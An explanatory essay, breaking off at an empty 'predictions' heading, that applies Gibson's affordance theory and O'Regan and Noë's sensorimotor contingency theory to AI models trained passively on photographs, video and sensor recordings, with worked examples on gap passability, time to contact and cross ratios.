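# Sensorimotor and ecological theories of perception applied to passively trained models

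## The question and the terms it needs

Ecological psychology and sensorimotor contingency theory both tie what a perceiver perceives to what its body can do. Both grew out of work on people and other animals, which move about and handle things from early in life. Many AI models instead learn from stored photographs, video or instrument readings, with no control over the movements that went into making the data. If the two theories are right about animals, it is an open question what such a model would pick out in the world, and whether a person would recognise it.

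The actions a flight of stairs allows can depend on the body using it. The American psychologist James Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, pointed out that whether steps allow a person to step up or down depends on the size of the person's legs. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on a four-legged robot with wheels for feet. With its legs held fixed so that it could only roll, the robot managed upward slopes of up to 10° and could descend stairs with steps up to 7 cm high, but it could not climb any stairs. When it also used its legs, it climbed steps of up to 23 cm with a success rate of at least 90% under one of its control programs.

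*TRISTAR* (2026) describes a drone, costing under 150 euros, that recognises stairs through a single camera and flies up them. Step height hardly matters to the drone because it never touches the steps, but it needs a sloping passage of air wide enough for its rotors. A model that has only seen photographs of stairs cannot climb them. It may name a staircase correctly and tell it from a ladder, but whatever it has learned about climbing comes from pictures of other bodies doing it. Engineers who want such a model to plan a route for a particular machine therefore specify which routes each kind of body can take. In *NaviTrace* (2025), a test in which a model traces a path across a photographed scene, the prompt specifies that people and legged robots can take the stairs, while wheeled delivery robots and cyclists cannot.

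### What the two theories claim

An *affordance*, in Gibson's terms, is what a thing or place allows a particular body to do. Gibson claims that animals ordinarily perceive affordances ahead of qualities such as colour or size. An affordance depends on both the surroundings and the animal, but it does not change with the animal's needs. For example, a letterbox still takes letters when nobody has one to post. He also claims that the light reaching the eye contains enough information for an animal to perceive affordances directly, without first identifying an object and then working out its uses. This information lies in *invariants*, which are patterns in sensory input that stay the same while other parts change.

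In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world that rests on practical knowledge of *sensorimotor contingencies*, the lawful ways sensory input changes when the perceiver makes a given movement. For instance, the image on the retina expands when the body moves forward. On their view, a perceiver sees when it explores its surroundings under these laws and uses its mastery of them. They also use these laws to distinguish the senses, so what makes vision visual is the particular way its input depends on movement.

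Nobody disputes that movement helps perception by changing what reaches the senses. *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes this from the stronger claim that action, or the capacity for it, is part of what perceiving is. If movement only delivers input, a recording of that input should work as well, no matter who did the moving. But a recording of any length leaves something out if perceiving partly consists in mastery of one's own movements.

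### Learning from recordings

A *passively trained model* learns from recorded data without choosing any action that affects the data. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) uses "passive" in much this sense, for training data that someone else selects rather than data the learner gathers itself. The term does not describe how much processing happens inside the model. Engineers usually train such a model by hiding part of the *sensor stream*, the sequence of readings from a sensor, and adjusting the model until it predicts the hidden part well. Language models are similarly trained to predict the next word of a text.

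The video model V-JEPA 2 is a good example because it was trained on three kinds of record, first photographs and video together and then recordings of a robot. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025, *V-JEPA 2*) cut video clips into small patches and removed some of them. One network, the encoder, turned the remaining patches into lists of numbers, and a second network predicted the numbers that the missing patches would have received. Training reduced the difference between these predictions and the numbers that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computed from the full clip. Because the model predicts these summaries of the patches rather than their pixels, it can ignore unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

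About a million of the training items were still photographs, which show layout and appearance but not motion. Assran and colleagues included them in the video training by repeating each one 16 times to make a short, static video. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that if a model's target is a single frame, no encoder can extract an object's instantaneous velocity from it, since the frame records only an instant.

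Most of the data was ordered video, more than a million hours of it. Video shows the order of events, but not what anyone was trying to do or which changes came from the person filming. If the picture slides to the left, the camera may have turned right or the scene may have moved. Animals can use an *efference copy*, an internal copy of a motor command, to tell changes they cause from changes in the world, but a video file contains nothing equivalent.

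In the last stage, Assran and colleagues used under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, this time including the arm's actions. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor to predict the next frame's summary from earlier frames and the action taken. The system could then plan by comparing the predicted outcomes of different actions, and it picked up and placed objects in two laboratories from which it had no data. Although the recordings included the arm's actions, the training was still passive, because passivity depends on who chooses the actions and the model chose none of them.

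A line of probability theory makes the difference between video and a record with actions exact. Write *a* for an action and π for the habits of whoever made the recording. Then

p(next | now) = Σₐ π(a | now) · p(next | now, a)

A model that predicts video learns the left-hand side. The right-hand side writes this as an average over the possible actions, weighted by how often the recorder took each one. Suppose people wearing head cameras reach the foot of a staircase, and nine in ten climb it while the tenth turns to the lift. A good model will give a climbing view a probability of 0.9. This will match the recordings, but the model will have no separate estimate of what happens when something on wheels drives at the bottom step, because nobody in the data did that.

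Results with robots are consistent with this. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 44,000 hours of first-person video. Training it only to predict future frames made its physics more plausible for objects it had not seen before, but made it respond less well to a robot's commands. To address this, they had another network infer a stand-in for the missing action from each pair of neighbouring frames. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) describes a robot controller that learns first from videos without recorded actions and then from demonstrations that include them.

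Researchers disagree about how much passive training limits what a system can learn. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) argue that a system trained purely by watching can continue a pattern but has nothing else to rely on when the pattern breaks, as when a traffic light fails. However, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that an agent trained only to imitate an expert's recorded experiments could later find and use causal links that were never in its training data. This is evidence against the stronger claims about the limits of passive learning, but because the recordings included the expert's actions, it doesn't show that video without a record of the actions would be enough.

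### Who moved the sensor

In the formula, π stands for the habits of whatever person, animal, vehicle or rule moved the sensor and acted on the scene while the data were recorded. These habits are the *recording policy*. A model that has never moved can still learn from data full of movement. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), for example, describes a video model trained on recordings from cameras that infants and young children wore on their heads. The movement in those recordings came from the children, who turned to look at things thousands of times, and also picked things up and crawled toward them.

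Even still photographs reflect a recording policy, because people tend to put what interests them in the middle of the frame. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes this tendency in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to train and test image models. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a matching bias in CLIP and its relatives, models that learn to pair pictures with captions. It tested how well 17 models identified the objects in photographs of two objects, such as a pot and a chair. All 17 did worse when one of the objects was off to the side or underneath, and the accuracy of one widely used version fell from 62.9% to 31.9%. Chew and colleagues traced the loss to a step inside the models. Information about the off-centre object is present in a model's representations of parts of the image, but disappears when the model pools them into a single summary.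 The study compared finished models and did not vary the framing of the training pictures, so it is unknown how much the photographers' framing contributes to the bias.

Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) come closer to isolating the effect in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*. They used existing head-camera videos and eye-tracking records of 38 toddlers and their caregivers playing with 24 toys. They cut small patches from the same footage in three ways: around the spot where the toddler was looking, around random spots, or from the centre of the view. They then trained the same learning program separately on each set. It recognised the toys with an accuracy of 0.863 after training on the toddlers' gaze, 0.736 after random gaze and 0.838 after patches from the centre. The result for the centre patches suggests that most of the benefit came from where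 the toddlers pointed their heads. The test pictures were also patches in which somebody was looking at a toy, which favours training on similar patches. Still, with the same program, rooms and toys, changing where the patches were cut was enough to change what the program learned.

### Whose categories

These terms help separate some questions that discussions of the subject often conflate. One is whether a model forms *action-relative categories* at all. These are groupings of situations by what a given body can do in them, or by how they respond to its actions. A model could sort the entrances of buildings by material and have no such category. If it grouped kerbs with staircases, and ramps with level pavement, it would be sorting them by whether a body on wheels can cross them.

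If a model does form categories relative to action, one can ask whose actions they are relative to, even if the model has no body. For example, its internal representations might group stairs, ladders and escalators together as ways up, and that grouping would reflect the bodies of the people who built, climbed and photographed them. The recording policy is the obvious place to look for whose actions a category is relative to, but it may not be the only one, since captions and labels also contain human groupings.

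A separate question is whether any of the categories are *body-foreign*, meaning that no human body's actions would single them out. A category can suit a non-human body without being body-foreign. The prompt in *NaviTrace* compares its wheeled robot to a wheelchair, and wheelchair users already divide a city into ramps and stairs in much the same way. A better candidate is the regions near walls and ceilings where a drone's own airflow rebounds and upsets its hovering, because no human movement divides a room that way. People can still understand this description, so a body-foreign category need not be unintelligible. An odd category also need not be body-foreign. CLIP's trouble with objects near the edge of a picture is strange, but it is unrelated to what any body can do.

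### Sensors and effectors

Two features of a system affect the answers. One is whether its sensor resembles a human sense, and the other is whether it acts and, if so, with what *effector*. An effector is anything a system acts with, such as a hand, wheel, gripper, thruster or software command. The two features can vary independently. For example, *RAEM* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that explored a five-floor stairwell using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

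| | No action of its own | Acts through an effector |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like sensor** | The video model of Assran and colleagues before its robot training | The drone in *TRISTAR*: one camera, rotors |
| **Non-human sensor** | A model trained on archived radar or sonar readings | The robot in *RAEM*: lidar, four legs |

When the sensor is a camera and the model does not act, nearly all the data come from people, so any action-relative categories should lean toward human ones. Archived radar weakens this link to human categories but does not give the model a new body. A satellite's orbit determines what is recorded, but the satellite does not climb or grasp anything, so the theories give less guidance about what a model would learn from its readings. A camera on a drone keeps the input roughly human but changes what the system can do with it. A system whose sensor and effector are both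 unlike ours has the most room to form categories foreign to the human body, but human groupings can still enter by other routes. For example, the lidar robot climbed a stairwell built for human legs, and its engineers supplied the rule that groups level patches of its map into stair treads.

People who hope to learn from a model by inspecting its internal representations need to know whether its categories match human ones, because the common tools assume they do. Chew and colleagues used one such tool, SpLiCE, on CLIP. It takes a list of human words, looks up the numbers that CLIP assigns to each, and searches for a small set of positively weighted words whose combination comes closest to the numbers for a picture. For a photograph of a dog and a table, "table" and "dog" were both among the highest-weighted words, but when the dog stood at the edge, "dog" dropped off the list. The method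 works well for finding a missing human concept, but it would work less well for a category that nobody has a word for. Such a category would fall into the part of the picture's numbers that the weighted words fail to reproduce, or be spread over several words that fit badly. The words for the dog and table also included "purchased" and "finished", and an inspector cannot tell from the list alone whether such words are noise or the trace of a grouping that people do not use.

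## Affordances and the body that perceives them

### The light around an observer

Gibson's account of vision begins with the light that fills a place whether or not anyone is there to see it, rather than with the image on the retina, where accounts usually begin. Light from the sun or a lamp bounces between surfaces until it reaches every point in the air from all sides. At each point, more light arrives from some directions than from others, because the surrounding surfaces differ in position, texture and pigment. Gibson called this pattern the *ambient optic array*. Mace (1986), in a chapter of *Approaches to Cognition*, describes the array as nested, with the sky and the ground as its largest parts outdoors and the ground divided into smaller and smaller parts. Seeing depends on differences in light across the array, so someone inside a perfectly even white fog sees nothing despite receiving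 plenty of light.

When an observer takes a step, nearly everything in the array shifts slightly, and the invariants are what stays the same. On level ground, for example, the horizon crosses every upright object at the height of the observer's eyes. It crosses a post twice that height at the midpoint, and continues to do so as the observer approaches and the post's image grows.

Movement also creates patterns that a still view lacks. Warren, in *Information is where you find it*, recounts that Gibson, while studying pilots during the Second World War, mounted a camera in the nose of an aircraft and projected the films of its landing glides. Everything on the screen streamed outward from the point toward which the aircraft was heading. A film of someone else's flight therefore still contains information about heading.

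People use this pattern, but not exclusively. Warren and colleagues had people walk to a target in virtual reality while the display shifted the point of outflow 10° away from the direction they were walking. With a lone target in the dark, people walked toward where it appeared to be, which took them along a curve. Their paths straightened as the experimenters added textured surfaces, which would be expected if people were steering by the outflow.

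Gibson also described looming, the explosive growth of a surface's image just before a collision. In the 1970s the psychologist David Lee showed that this growth gives the time left before contact. Take an object of width W at distance d, approaching at a steady speed v. For small angles its visual angle θ is about W/d, in radians, and the angle grows at the rate Wv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

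θ ÷ (dθ/dt) = (W/d) ÷ (Wv/d²) = d/v

and distance divided by speed is the time to contact. A van 2 m wide, 20 m away and approaching at 10 m per second fills 0.1 radians, or just under 6°. The angle is growing by 0.05 radians per second, so contact is 2 seconds away. A cart 1 m wide, 10 m away and approaching at 5 m per second fills the same angle, which grows at the same rate. Nobody could tell the van from the cart by these two numbers, but both will arrive in 2 seconds.

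The formula assumes a steady speed and a head-on approach. Within those limits it doesn't depend on the object's size or the observer's body, so a model trained on video could in principle learn it from the frames alone. An invariant of this kind is a property of the light and holds no matter who moves the camera, whereas a sensorimotor contingency links input to the perceiver's own movements. The body matters at the next step, when the perceiver has to know whether 2 seconds is long enough to stop or get out of the way.

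### Measuring a place against a body

A surface supports an animal if it is roughly horizontal, flat, large enough and rigid. All four properties can be measured in standard units, but Gibson points out that you can't tell from these measurements alone whether the surface affords support, because how large and rigid it must be depends on the animal's size and weight. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. Similarly, a seat is a supporting surface at knee height, so a seat for a child has to be lower than one for an adult.

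The claim that animals perceive affordances directly rests on how Gibson describes the world. In *The Meaningful Environment*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he argues that people would have to add meanings themselves if they perceived the entities of physics, but can discover meanings if they perceive surfaces and layouts at the scale of their own lives. A combination of invariants that always occur together is itself an invariant, and Gibson sees no reason why an animal should have to detect the parts first and then assemble them. The object's name doesn't matter either. A stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and someone who sees what it is good for can call it anything.

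This information is also about the observer. People see their own hands, feet and nose at the edges of the optic array, and in Gibson's view they perceive the world and themselves together. Footage from a head camera keeps some of this information because the wearer's hands enter the picture, but footage from a camera on a pole doesn't show an observer's body.

Experimenters measured affordances by dividing a dimension of the environment by a dimension of the body. In 1984 Warren asked people of different heights which steps they could climb. Their limits differed in centimetres but fell at about the same fraction of leg length, 0.88, according to *Climbability*, a short web article on the study. Leg length here means standing height minus sitting height, so a person who measures 170 cm standing and 90 cm sitting has legs of 80 cm and a limit of about 70 cm. Warren also measured the energy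 people used in climbing, and found that they preferred the look of steps close to the height that took the least energy.

Warren and Suzanne Whang (1987) did the same for doorways. When large and small adults walked through openings of various widths, they began to turn their shoulders once the opening was narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. When other participants only looked and said whether they could walk straight through, they put the limit at 1.16 times their shoulder width. Warren suggests that slightly different instructions may explain the difference. In both cases, the results for large and small people differed in centimetres but matched once the experimenters divided by shoulder width. The judgments were also the same whether people looked with one eye from a fixed spot or with both eyes while walking. Perceiving whether a gap is passable therefore doesn't require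 movement at the moment of looking, which is encouraging for a model given only still images.

It does require some way of getting the body into the optics. A wide gap far away and a narrow one close by can fill the same visual angle. For a creature standing on the ground, the missing scale is the height of its eyes. If E is eye height, G the width of the gap, α the angle from the horizon down to the foot of the gap and β half the gap's horizontal visual angle, then

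G/E = 2 tan β / tan α

A gap's width in eye heights equals 2 tan β / tan α, where α is the angle from the horizon down to the gap's foot and β is half the angle the gap spans. If the eyes are 1.6 m high and the gap is 0.8 m wide, then from 4 m away tan α is 0.4 and tan β is 0.1, so the ratio is 0.5. From 8 m both tangents halve and the ratio is still 0.5. Shoulders are about a quarter as wide as the eyes are high, so the narrowest gap people judged passable, 1.16 shoulder widths, is about 0.29 eye heights. Warren and Whang tested whether people use eye height in this way by secretly raising the floor beyond the screen they looked through, which made the gap's foot appear closer to the horizon. People then accepted narrower gaps. Their limit was 0.29 of the lower eye height that the false floor implied, compared with 0.28 of their eye height on the ordinary floor.

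Leonard Mark (1987) changed the body instead, by putting blocks under people's feet and asking them to judge the highest seat they could sit on and the highest step they could climb. Suppose a person's eyes are at 160 cm and the highest usable seat is at 80 cm, half of eye height. On 10 cm blocks the eyes rise to 170 cm, so the old ratio predicts a highest seat of 85 cm, but the person can now use one at 90 cm. Mark's participants were wrong at first but improved over repeated judgments, without practising either action on the blocks. In a follow-up by Mark and colleagues (1990), people improved when they could make small movements, such as swaying or walking about, but not when they had to keep still. They seem to have learned their new body scale from their own movement, without needing to practise sitting or climbing. Other actions require more specific practice. Warren cites work in which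 people learned which gaps they could fit through by squeezing through them, and in which locusts had to walk across gaps after each moult to learn which ones their new bodies could step over.

Eye height can't give a flying animal a fixed scale, because its height above the ground keeps changing. Bumblebees of all sizes nonetheless start to turn sideways when a gap is narrower than about two of their own wingspans. They hover in front of narrow gaps and swing from side to side, and the average number of passes rises to ten at the narrowest gap. Warren proposes that this swinging provides the scale. A hovering body that rolls by a small angle ρ accelerates sideways at gρ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so its speed t seconds after starting from rest is gρt. A roll of 0.1 radians held for 0.2 seconds gives about 0.2 m per second. If an edge in a direction at right angles to this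 motion then sweeps across the view at 2 radians per second, it is 0.2/2 = 0.1 m away. Doing this for both edges gives the width of the gap.

The roll angle in this calculation comes from sensors in the bee's neck. A perfect film from the bee's position would not include that angle, so it would not reveal the gap's size unless something of known size was in view. Gap widths can be calculated from film shot by walkers, because the horizon formula works for any camera at a fairly constant height above the ground, but the widths are in units of that camera's height. A model trained on footage from head-mounted cameras could learn that the wearer fits through gaps wider than 0.29 camera heights. If the model applied the same rule to pictures from a delivery robot whose camera sits 50 cm above the ground, it would classify 15 cm gaps as passable.

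### Five places and three bodies

The same ratios show which places different bodies can get past. In this comparison, a person with shoulders 42 cm wide must get past on foot, without swimming or using hands. A wheeled robot 45 cm wide that cannot lift its wheels must roll past, and a drone 80 cm across must fly past while level.

| Place | Person | Wheeled robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, 60 cm wide, between two high walls | yes | yes | no |
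| Step, 18 cm up | yes | no | yes |
| Ledge, 2 m up a wall | no | no | yes |
| Pond, 2 m deep | no | no | yes |
| Paved slope of 8° | yes | yes | yes |

For the person, the gap, the step and the slope belong together. For the robot, the step belongs with the ledge and the pond instead. For the drone, only the gap is a barrier, and the other four are open air with something underneath. These groupings cross-cut, so none is a finer or coarser version of another. Of the step and the gap, which the person groups together, only the step is a barrier for the robot and only the gap is a barrier for the drone.

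Affordances also depend on the action. If the drone needs to land, the pond, which was as good as the slope, becomes the worst of the five places. The table lists the affordances that exist, not what the drone's software perceives, and a drone with a poor camera could miss all of them.

Animals sort things in this way too. On the South African coast, limpets above a certain size attack a small predatory snail but flee from a larger predatory starfish. Even larger limpets attack both. A biologist would class both species as limpet predators in every case, but whether a limpet attacks or flees from each one depends on the limpet's size.

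### What kind of thing an affordance is

Gibson wrote that an affordance is a fact about both the environment and behaviour, which left later theorists room to disagree. Michael Turvey (1992) treats affordances as dispositions, like solubility. Sugar is soluble even when it is dry, and it dissolves when put in water. Likewise, a step is climbable even when no one is there, and climbing happens when a body with the matching property, which Turvey calls an effectivity, comes to the step. This view fits Gibson's remark that the environment may offer ways of life that no animal has yet taken up.

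Anthony Chemero (2003) objects that abilities don't behave like dispositions. Sugar always dissolves when the conditions are right, but a capable climber sometimes trips on an easy step. Chemero therefore treats an affordance as a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its situation. On this account, body size matters only as a rough guide to ability. The robot with wheels for feet supports this point, because its legs stayed the same length but it could climb stairs only when it used them.

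Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein (2014) widen the relation to include a community. They define affordances as possibilities for action that depend on the abilities available in a form of life, meaning the settled practices that a group shares. Gibson's letterbox, for example, affords letter-posting to a person who can write, in a community with a postal system. Measuring the person's arm against the slot would not reveal this affordance.

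A related question is how much of a body one needs to perceive an affordance. Some neuroscientists hold that people see what they can do by simulating the action in the brain's motor system. Declerck (2015), in *How we remember what we can do*, replies that people are aware of far more possibilities at any moment than a brain could simulate, and that what objects afford does not depend on what a person can do right now. Declerck proposes that people judge what they can do by their past actions, registering how far their arm has reached in the same visual terms in which they see distance. This would explain evidence that an action can still be treated as available after a person has lost the ability to perform it. A perceiver would then need a history of acting, but not a current ability to act.

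These views have different implications for a model with no body. If affordances are dispositions, climbability is a property of the step, and a model could learn it as it might learn that sugar dissolves. The test would be whether its answers change correctly when the climber's legs are longer. On Chemero's view, a video model that never acts has no abilities, so nothing affords it anything, and at best it can represent relations between steps and other creatures. People also learn to do this, but Gibson notes that a child begins with what things afford her and must then learn what they afford others. The model would have to learn what things afford others without that starting point. On Rietveld and Kiverstein's view, the model would be most likely to learn the uses of letterboxes and chairs, because the recordings are full of human practices, but it would learn them only by watching. Whether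 brains or networks group things by what they afford is an empirical question.

### The charge that the theory is empty

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, defend the view that perception involves inference, and they argue that Gibson's alternative explains nothing until it limits what can count as an invariant and as "direct pickup". Without those limits, explanations are too easy to produce to have any value. One could say that people see that something is a shoe by picking up the property of being a shoe, an invariant that all and only shoes share. One could likewise say that an art expert recognises a genuine Leonardo by picking up the property of having been painted by Leonardo.

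One could repair Gibson's theory by allowing direct perception only of properties that laws connect to patterns in light. Fodor and Pylyshyn think this restriction is roughly right but incompatible with his larger claims. Laws of optics connect light with texture and shape. No law describes how light reflects from edible things as such, or from writing implements, because the members of either group have no optical property in common. People must therefore see the shape and colour and infer the rest, which is the view Gibson rejected.

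Mistakes raise a further difficulty. Gibson says that people who walk into closed glass doors, and infants who refuse to crawl over a sheet of glass above a drop, pick up misinformation. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that if direct perception is by definition correct, the theory doesn't explain what happens when people err. They find it inconceivable that correct and mistaken perception use different kinds of mechanism. If perception is inference, the same mechanism can produce both.

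Ecological psychologists accepted the demand for laws and limited perception to what such laws cover. On their account, perceiving is what keeps an animal's activity adjusted to its surroundings, while judging that a painting is a Leonardo is a different activity that may well involve inference. They also objected in turn that inference needs hypotheses about the world to test against the evidence, so a theory on which all perception involves inference has to explain where the first hypotheses came from.

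The best reply is an invariant specific enough to be proved wrong. Warren describes one in *Gnathonemus petersii*, an African fish that navigates by weak electric pulses. A nearby object casts an electric "shadow" on the fish's skin. The shadow's size and strength both vary with the object's size and distance, so neither alone reveals the distance. But the ratio of the edge's steepness to the shadow's peak strength depends on distance and hardly at all on the size, shape or material of most objects. Metal spheres are an exception, with a ratio so low that a sphere 3 cm away should seem as far off as a cube at 4.5 cm. When researchers trained fish to swim to the nearer of two objects, the fish misjudged the distance of spheres by the predicted 1.5 cm. The same mechanism produces both the correct judgments and the error, which occurs only with an object the fish would rarely meet in a river.

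This answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection for distance in electric fish, and Warren and Whang's false-floor experiment does much the same for gaps. The objection still stands for properties such as being edible or being a pencil. Nobody has found an optical variable for being a pencil, and if we don't perceive such properties, then we also don't perceive many of the affordances Gibson himself listed, including that a letterbox can be used to post letters. The theory is strong for affordances that depend on geometry and mechanics, but much weaker for those that depend on chemistry or custom.

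Warren also disputes the suggestion that the regularities of an animal's surroundings are just another form of prior knowledge. A fish can swim without knowing hydrodynamics, and a visual system can likewise be adapted to the patterns that gravity produces without representing any facts about gravity. A trained network might be tuned in the same way, but its training rewards the use of any regularity that improves prediction, whether or not it is lawful. Warren mentions a simulation by Michael Kalish in which a small network learned to catch a ball. Learning sped up once the correlation between the network's visual input and the ball's landing point passed 0.90, and sped up sharply past 0.95. Near-lawful patterns were easier to learn, but the network could use weaker ones too. A model trained on video can therefore recognise pencils by the things that appear with them, such as desks, paper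 and hands, without any law that connects light to writing.

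## Sensorimotor contingencies and what they predict about recordings

Ecological psychologists rely on laws that connect surfaces with patterns in light, while O'Regan and Noë build their theory on laws that connect a perceiver's movements with the changes in input that follow. They start from the puzzle that nerve signals from the eye and the ear take much the same form, and nothing in the signals marks them as sight or sound. The nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller held that each sense owes its character to its own nerve pathways. O'Regan and Noë reply that pointing to a pathway does not explain why activity in it should amount to seeing.

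### A vessel with scrambled cables

O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to a team of engineers exploring the wreck of the Titanic with a remote-controlled vessel. A sea monster has mixed up the connections in the control cable, so the screens and dials no longer make sense and the levers no longer have their usual effects. By pressing buttons and watching how the panel changes, the engineers should in time be able to work out which buttons steer the vessel, which lights belong to sensors on its hull and which to sensors on its arms.

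The method also works for sonar and robot arms, which no human has, because it uses only the pattern that links button presses to changes on the panel. If a sense is a set of such laws, sonar could support a sense of its own that is neither sight nor hearing. The example makes the job look easier than it is for a newborn brain or an untrained network, because the engineers already know that the vessel has cameras and arms and moves through water. They only have to match signals to a known list.

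Some of the laws come from the sensory apparatus and hold whatever is in front of it. When an eye turns, the image shifts and stretches depending on the size of the turn, the curve of the retina and the optics of the eye. A blink blanks the image but doesn't affect sound. Turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, and moving toward the source makes the sound louder but barely changes its pitch.

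Other laws come from the object. As a viewer walks round a jug, the handle disappears behind the body and comes out on the other side, which never happens with a bottle. O'Regan and Noë propose that the visual quality of a shape is the set of distortions it would undergo as the viewer or the object moved. They mention a patient who was blind from birth until an operation and was surprised that a round coin became an ellipse when it turned. The laws for touching the same shapes are different, since a hand can close around a jug and has no point of view.

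They expect a network connected to an eye-like sensor and a motor to learn the laws of its apparatus first, because those hold in any reasonably varied scene. In doing so, it would learn to separate what it can control from what it can't. A lidar scanner also has such laws. It works in the dark, and if it spins on the spot, every reading shifts by the same angle while the distances stay the same. But the near side of a jug hides the far side from a lidar scanner just as it does from an eye. Two systems with different sensors could therefore learn the same things about shapes and still differ in everything that depends on the sensor.

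### A missile that has to keep its target in view

A perceiver must also have mastered these laws, and O'Regan and Noë explain mastery with the example of a missile that homes in on an aircraft. When the missile turns left, the image of the aircraft moves right across its sights, and when the missile slows down, the image shrinks. A guidance system that allows for these changes is "tuned to" the laws of tracking. If the aircraft slips out of view for a moment, the missile is still tracking it, provided the system can turn the missile to bring the aircraft back into view. In the same way, they argue, a person goes on seeing while their eyes jump from one point to another, even though the image is briefly a smear.

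A system must be using its mastery of sensorimotor contingencies at the time it perceives. The guidance system might store separate programs for following aircraft with different speeds and ways of turning, but it runs only the one that fits its current target. Such programs would sort aircraft by how they behave in a chase. A bomber and an airliner that turned alike would fall into one group, and a single aircraft might change groups after dropping a heavy load. Each group would be an action-relative category in a system with an effector that no person has. The category is less clearly body-foreign, because a person chasing another also has reason to care how sharply the other can turn.

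What counts as mastery depends on the system's purpose. The same guidance system could run a fairground ride, where it should lunge and brake hard enough to frighten people. The sensor and the physics would be the same, but the system would have a different set of laws to master. Predicting a machine's categories therefore requires knowing its task as well as its sensors and effectors.

In a commentary printed with the article, the philosopher Robert Van Gulick pointed out that real cruise missiles navigate by comparing the ground below with stored maps. He took these maps to be ordinary internal representations, which the theory was supposed to do without. O'Regan and Noë accept that perceivers store information, but hold that seeing consists in using it. The maps also come from someone else's survey, so such a missile steers partly by a recording.

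### One number, many movements

Movement is central to both theories, and many readers have treated them as versions of one idea. Mossio and Taraborelli (2008), in *Action-Dependent Perceptual Invariants*, argue that the theories disagree about what a perceiver picks up. An ecological invariant depends on a transformation of the input, such as the stretching and shrinking that occur as the viewpoint changes, and anything that produces the transformation will reveal it. A sensorimotor invariant is a relation between a change in the input and the specific movement that produced it. If a different movement produces the same change, only the sensorimotor invariant differs.

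Their example of an ecological invariant is the *cross ratio*. For four points A, B, C and D in order along a straight line, it is

(AD × BC) ÷ (AC × BD)

where AD is the distance from A to D, and so on. Suppose the points are four posts at equal intervals along a straight fence. Taking one interval as the unit, AD is 3, BC is 1, and AC and BD are both 2, so the cross ratio is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

A camera now stands 2 m from the first post, facing it, and the fence runs off to the right so that each post is 1 m farther right and 1 m farther away than the one before. On an upright sheet of glass 60 cm in front of the camera, the posts appear at 0, 20, 30 and 36 cm from the centre. The intervals are now very unequal, but the ratio (36 × 10) ÷ (30 × 16) is still 0.75. If the camera and glass move forward by 1 m, the posts appear at 0, 30, 40 and 45 cm, and (45 × 10) ÷ (40 × 15) is again 0.75. Sliding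 the third post halfway to the fourth, however, raises the ratio to 0.9.

A steady cross ratio is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the thing in view is rigid. A fence that stretched evenly would also keep its ratio, and Mossio and Taraborelli note that complex cases need further information. It matters for their argument that the calculation contains no term for who or what moved, so a film contains the ratio whether someone carried the camera past the fence or the fence went past on a lorry.

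Ecological psychologists count this as an advantage, because it lets animals get the same information by different means. Hummingbirds use sight to gauge the time left before contact as they slow their approach, and bats seem to do the same with echoes. An invariant of this kind can carry over between sensors and between ways of moving.

In O'Regan and Noë's example of a straight line, an eye moves along a very long line and the image keeps falling on the same receptors, so the input does not change. This would hold even if the optic nerve were scrambled or the lens distorted everything, so the brain could detect straightness without information about how its signals are wired. But the unchanging input indicates straightness only to a perceiver that has just moved. A camera filming nothing but the line would record identical frames whether it slid along the line or stood still.

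### What a film leaves out

Mossio and Taraborelli borrow a formal version of a sensorimotor law from David Philipona and colleagues. Write M for the motor commands, P for the position of the body and its sensors, E for the surroundings and S for the sensory input. The commands determine the position, and the position and the surroundings together determine the input:

P = f(M) and S = g(P, E), so S = g(f(M), E)

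On one motorised mount, a command of 100 motor steps turns a camera 10° to the right, which is a fact about f. The turn moves the image of a distant tower 10° to the left, which is a fact about g. A second mount might need 40 steps for the same turn, or have its motor wired in reverse, but a 10° turn to the right would still move the tower's image 10° to the left. The formula is a simplification because position can also depend on the surroundings, as when a current pushes the underwater vessel however the levers are set.

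A film consists of values of S. If it shows enough detail, a learner can often work out how the camera turned and travelled, and so learn a good deal about g. But the learner can't work out f, because the film doesn't record the commands. A film of the tower moving left would look the same whether a person had turned their neck, twisted at the waist or sat in a turning chair.

In *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, Pak (2023) distinguishes sensorimotor constraints from sensorimotor habits. A *sensorimotor constraint* is a physical law that links a movement to its effect on the input, such as the downward flow of the view when someone looks up. It holds for any agent that has the same kind of sensor and moves in similar ways. A *sensorimotor habit* takes time to develop and needs a closed loop between acting and sensing. For example, a fielder can catch a ball by running so that it appears to rise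 at a steady speed and grow at a steady rate. Film from a camera on her cap would show the effects of many constraints and the results of her habit. But a model trained on the film could not practise the habit, because the model's mistakes would not change the next frame.

Suppose instead that the engineers in the scrambled vessel can't press any buttons and have only a video of the panel from another crew's dive. They could notice which lights tend to change together, and might guess that one bank belongs to the cameras and another to the sonar, but they couldn't tell which button does what. If they also had a log of the other crew's button presses, they could work out most of the controls, except for any button the crew never touched and any two that the crew always pressed together.

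### The predictions

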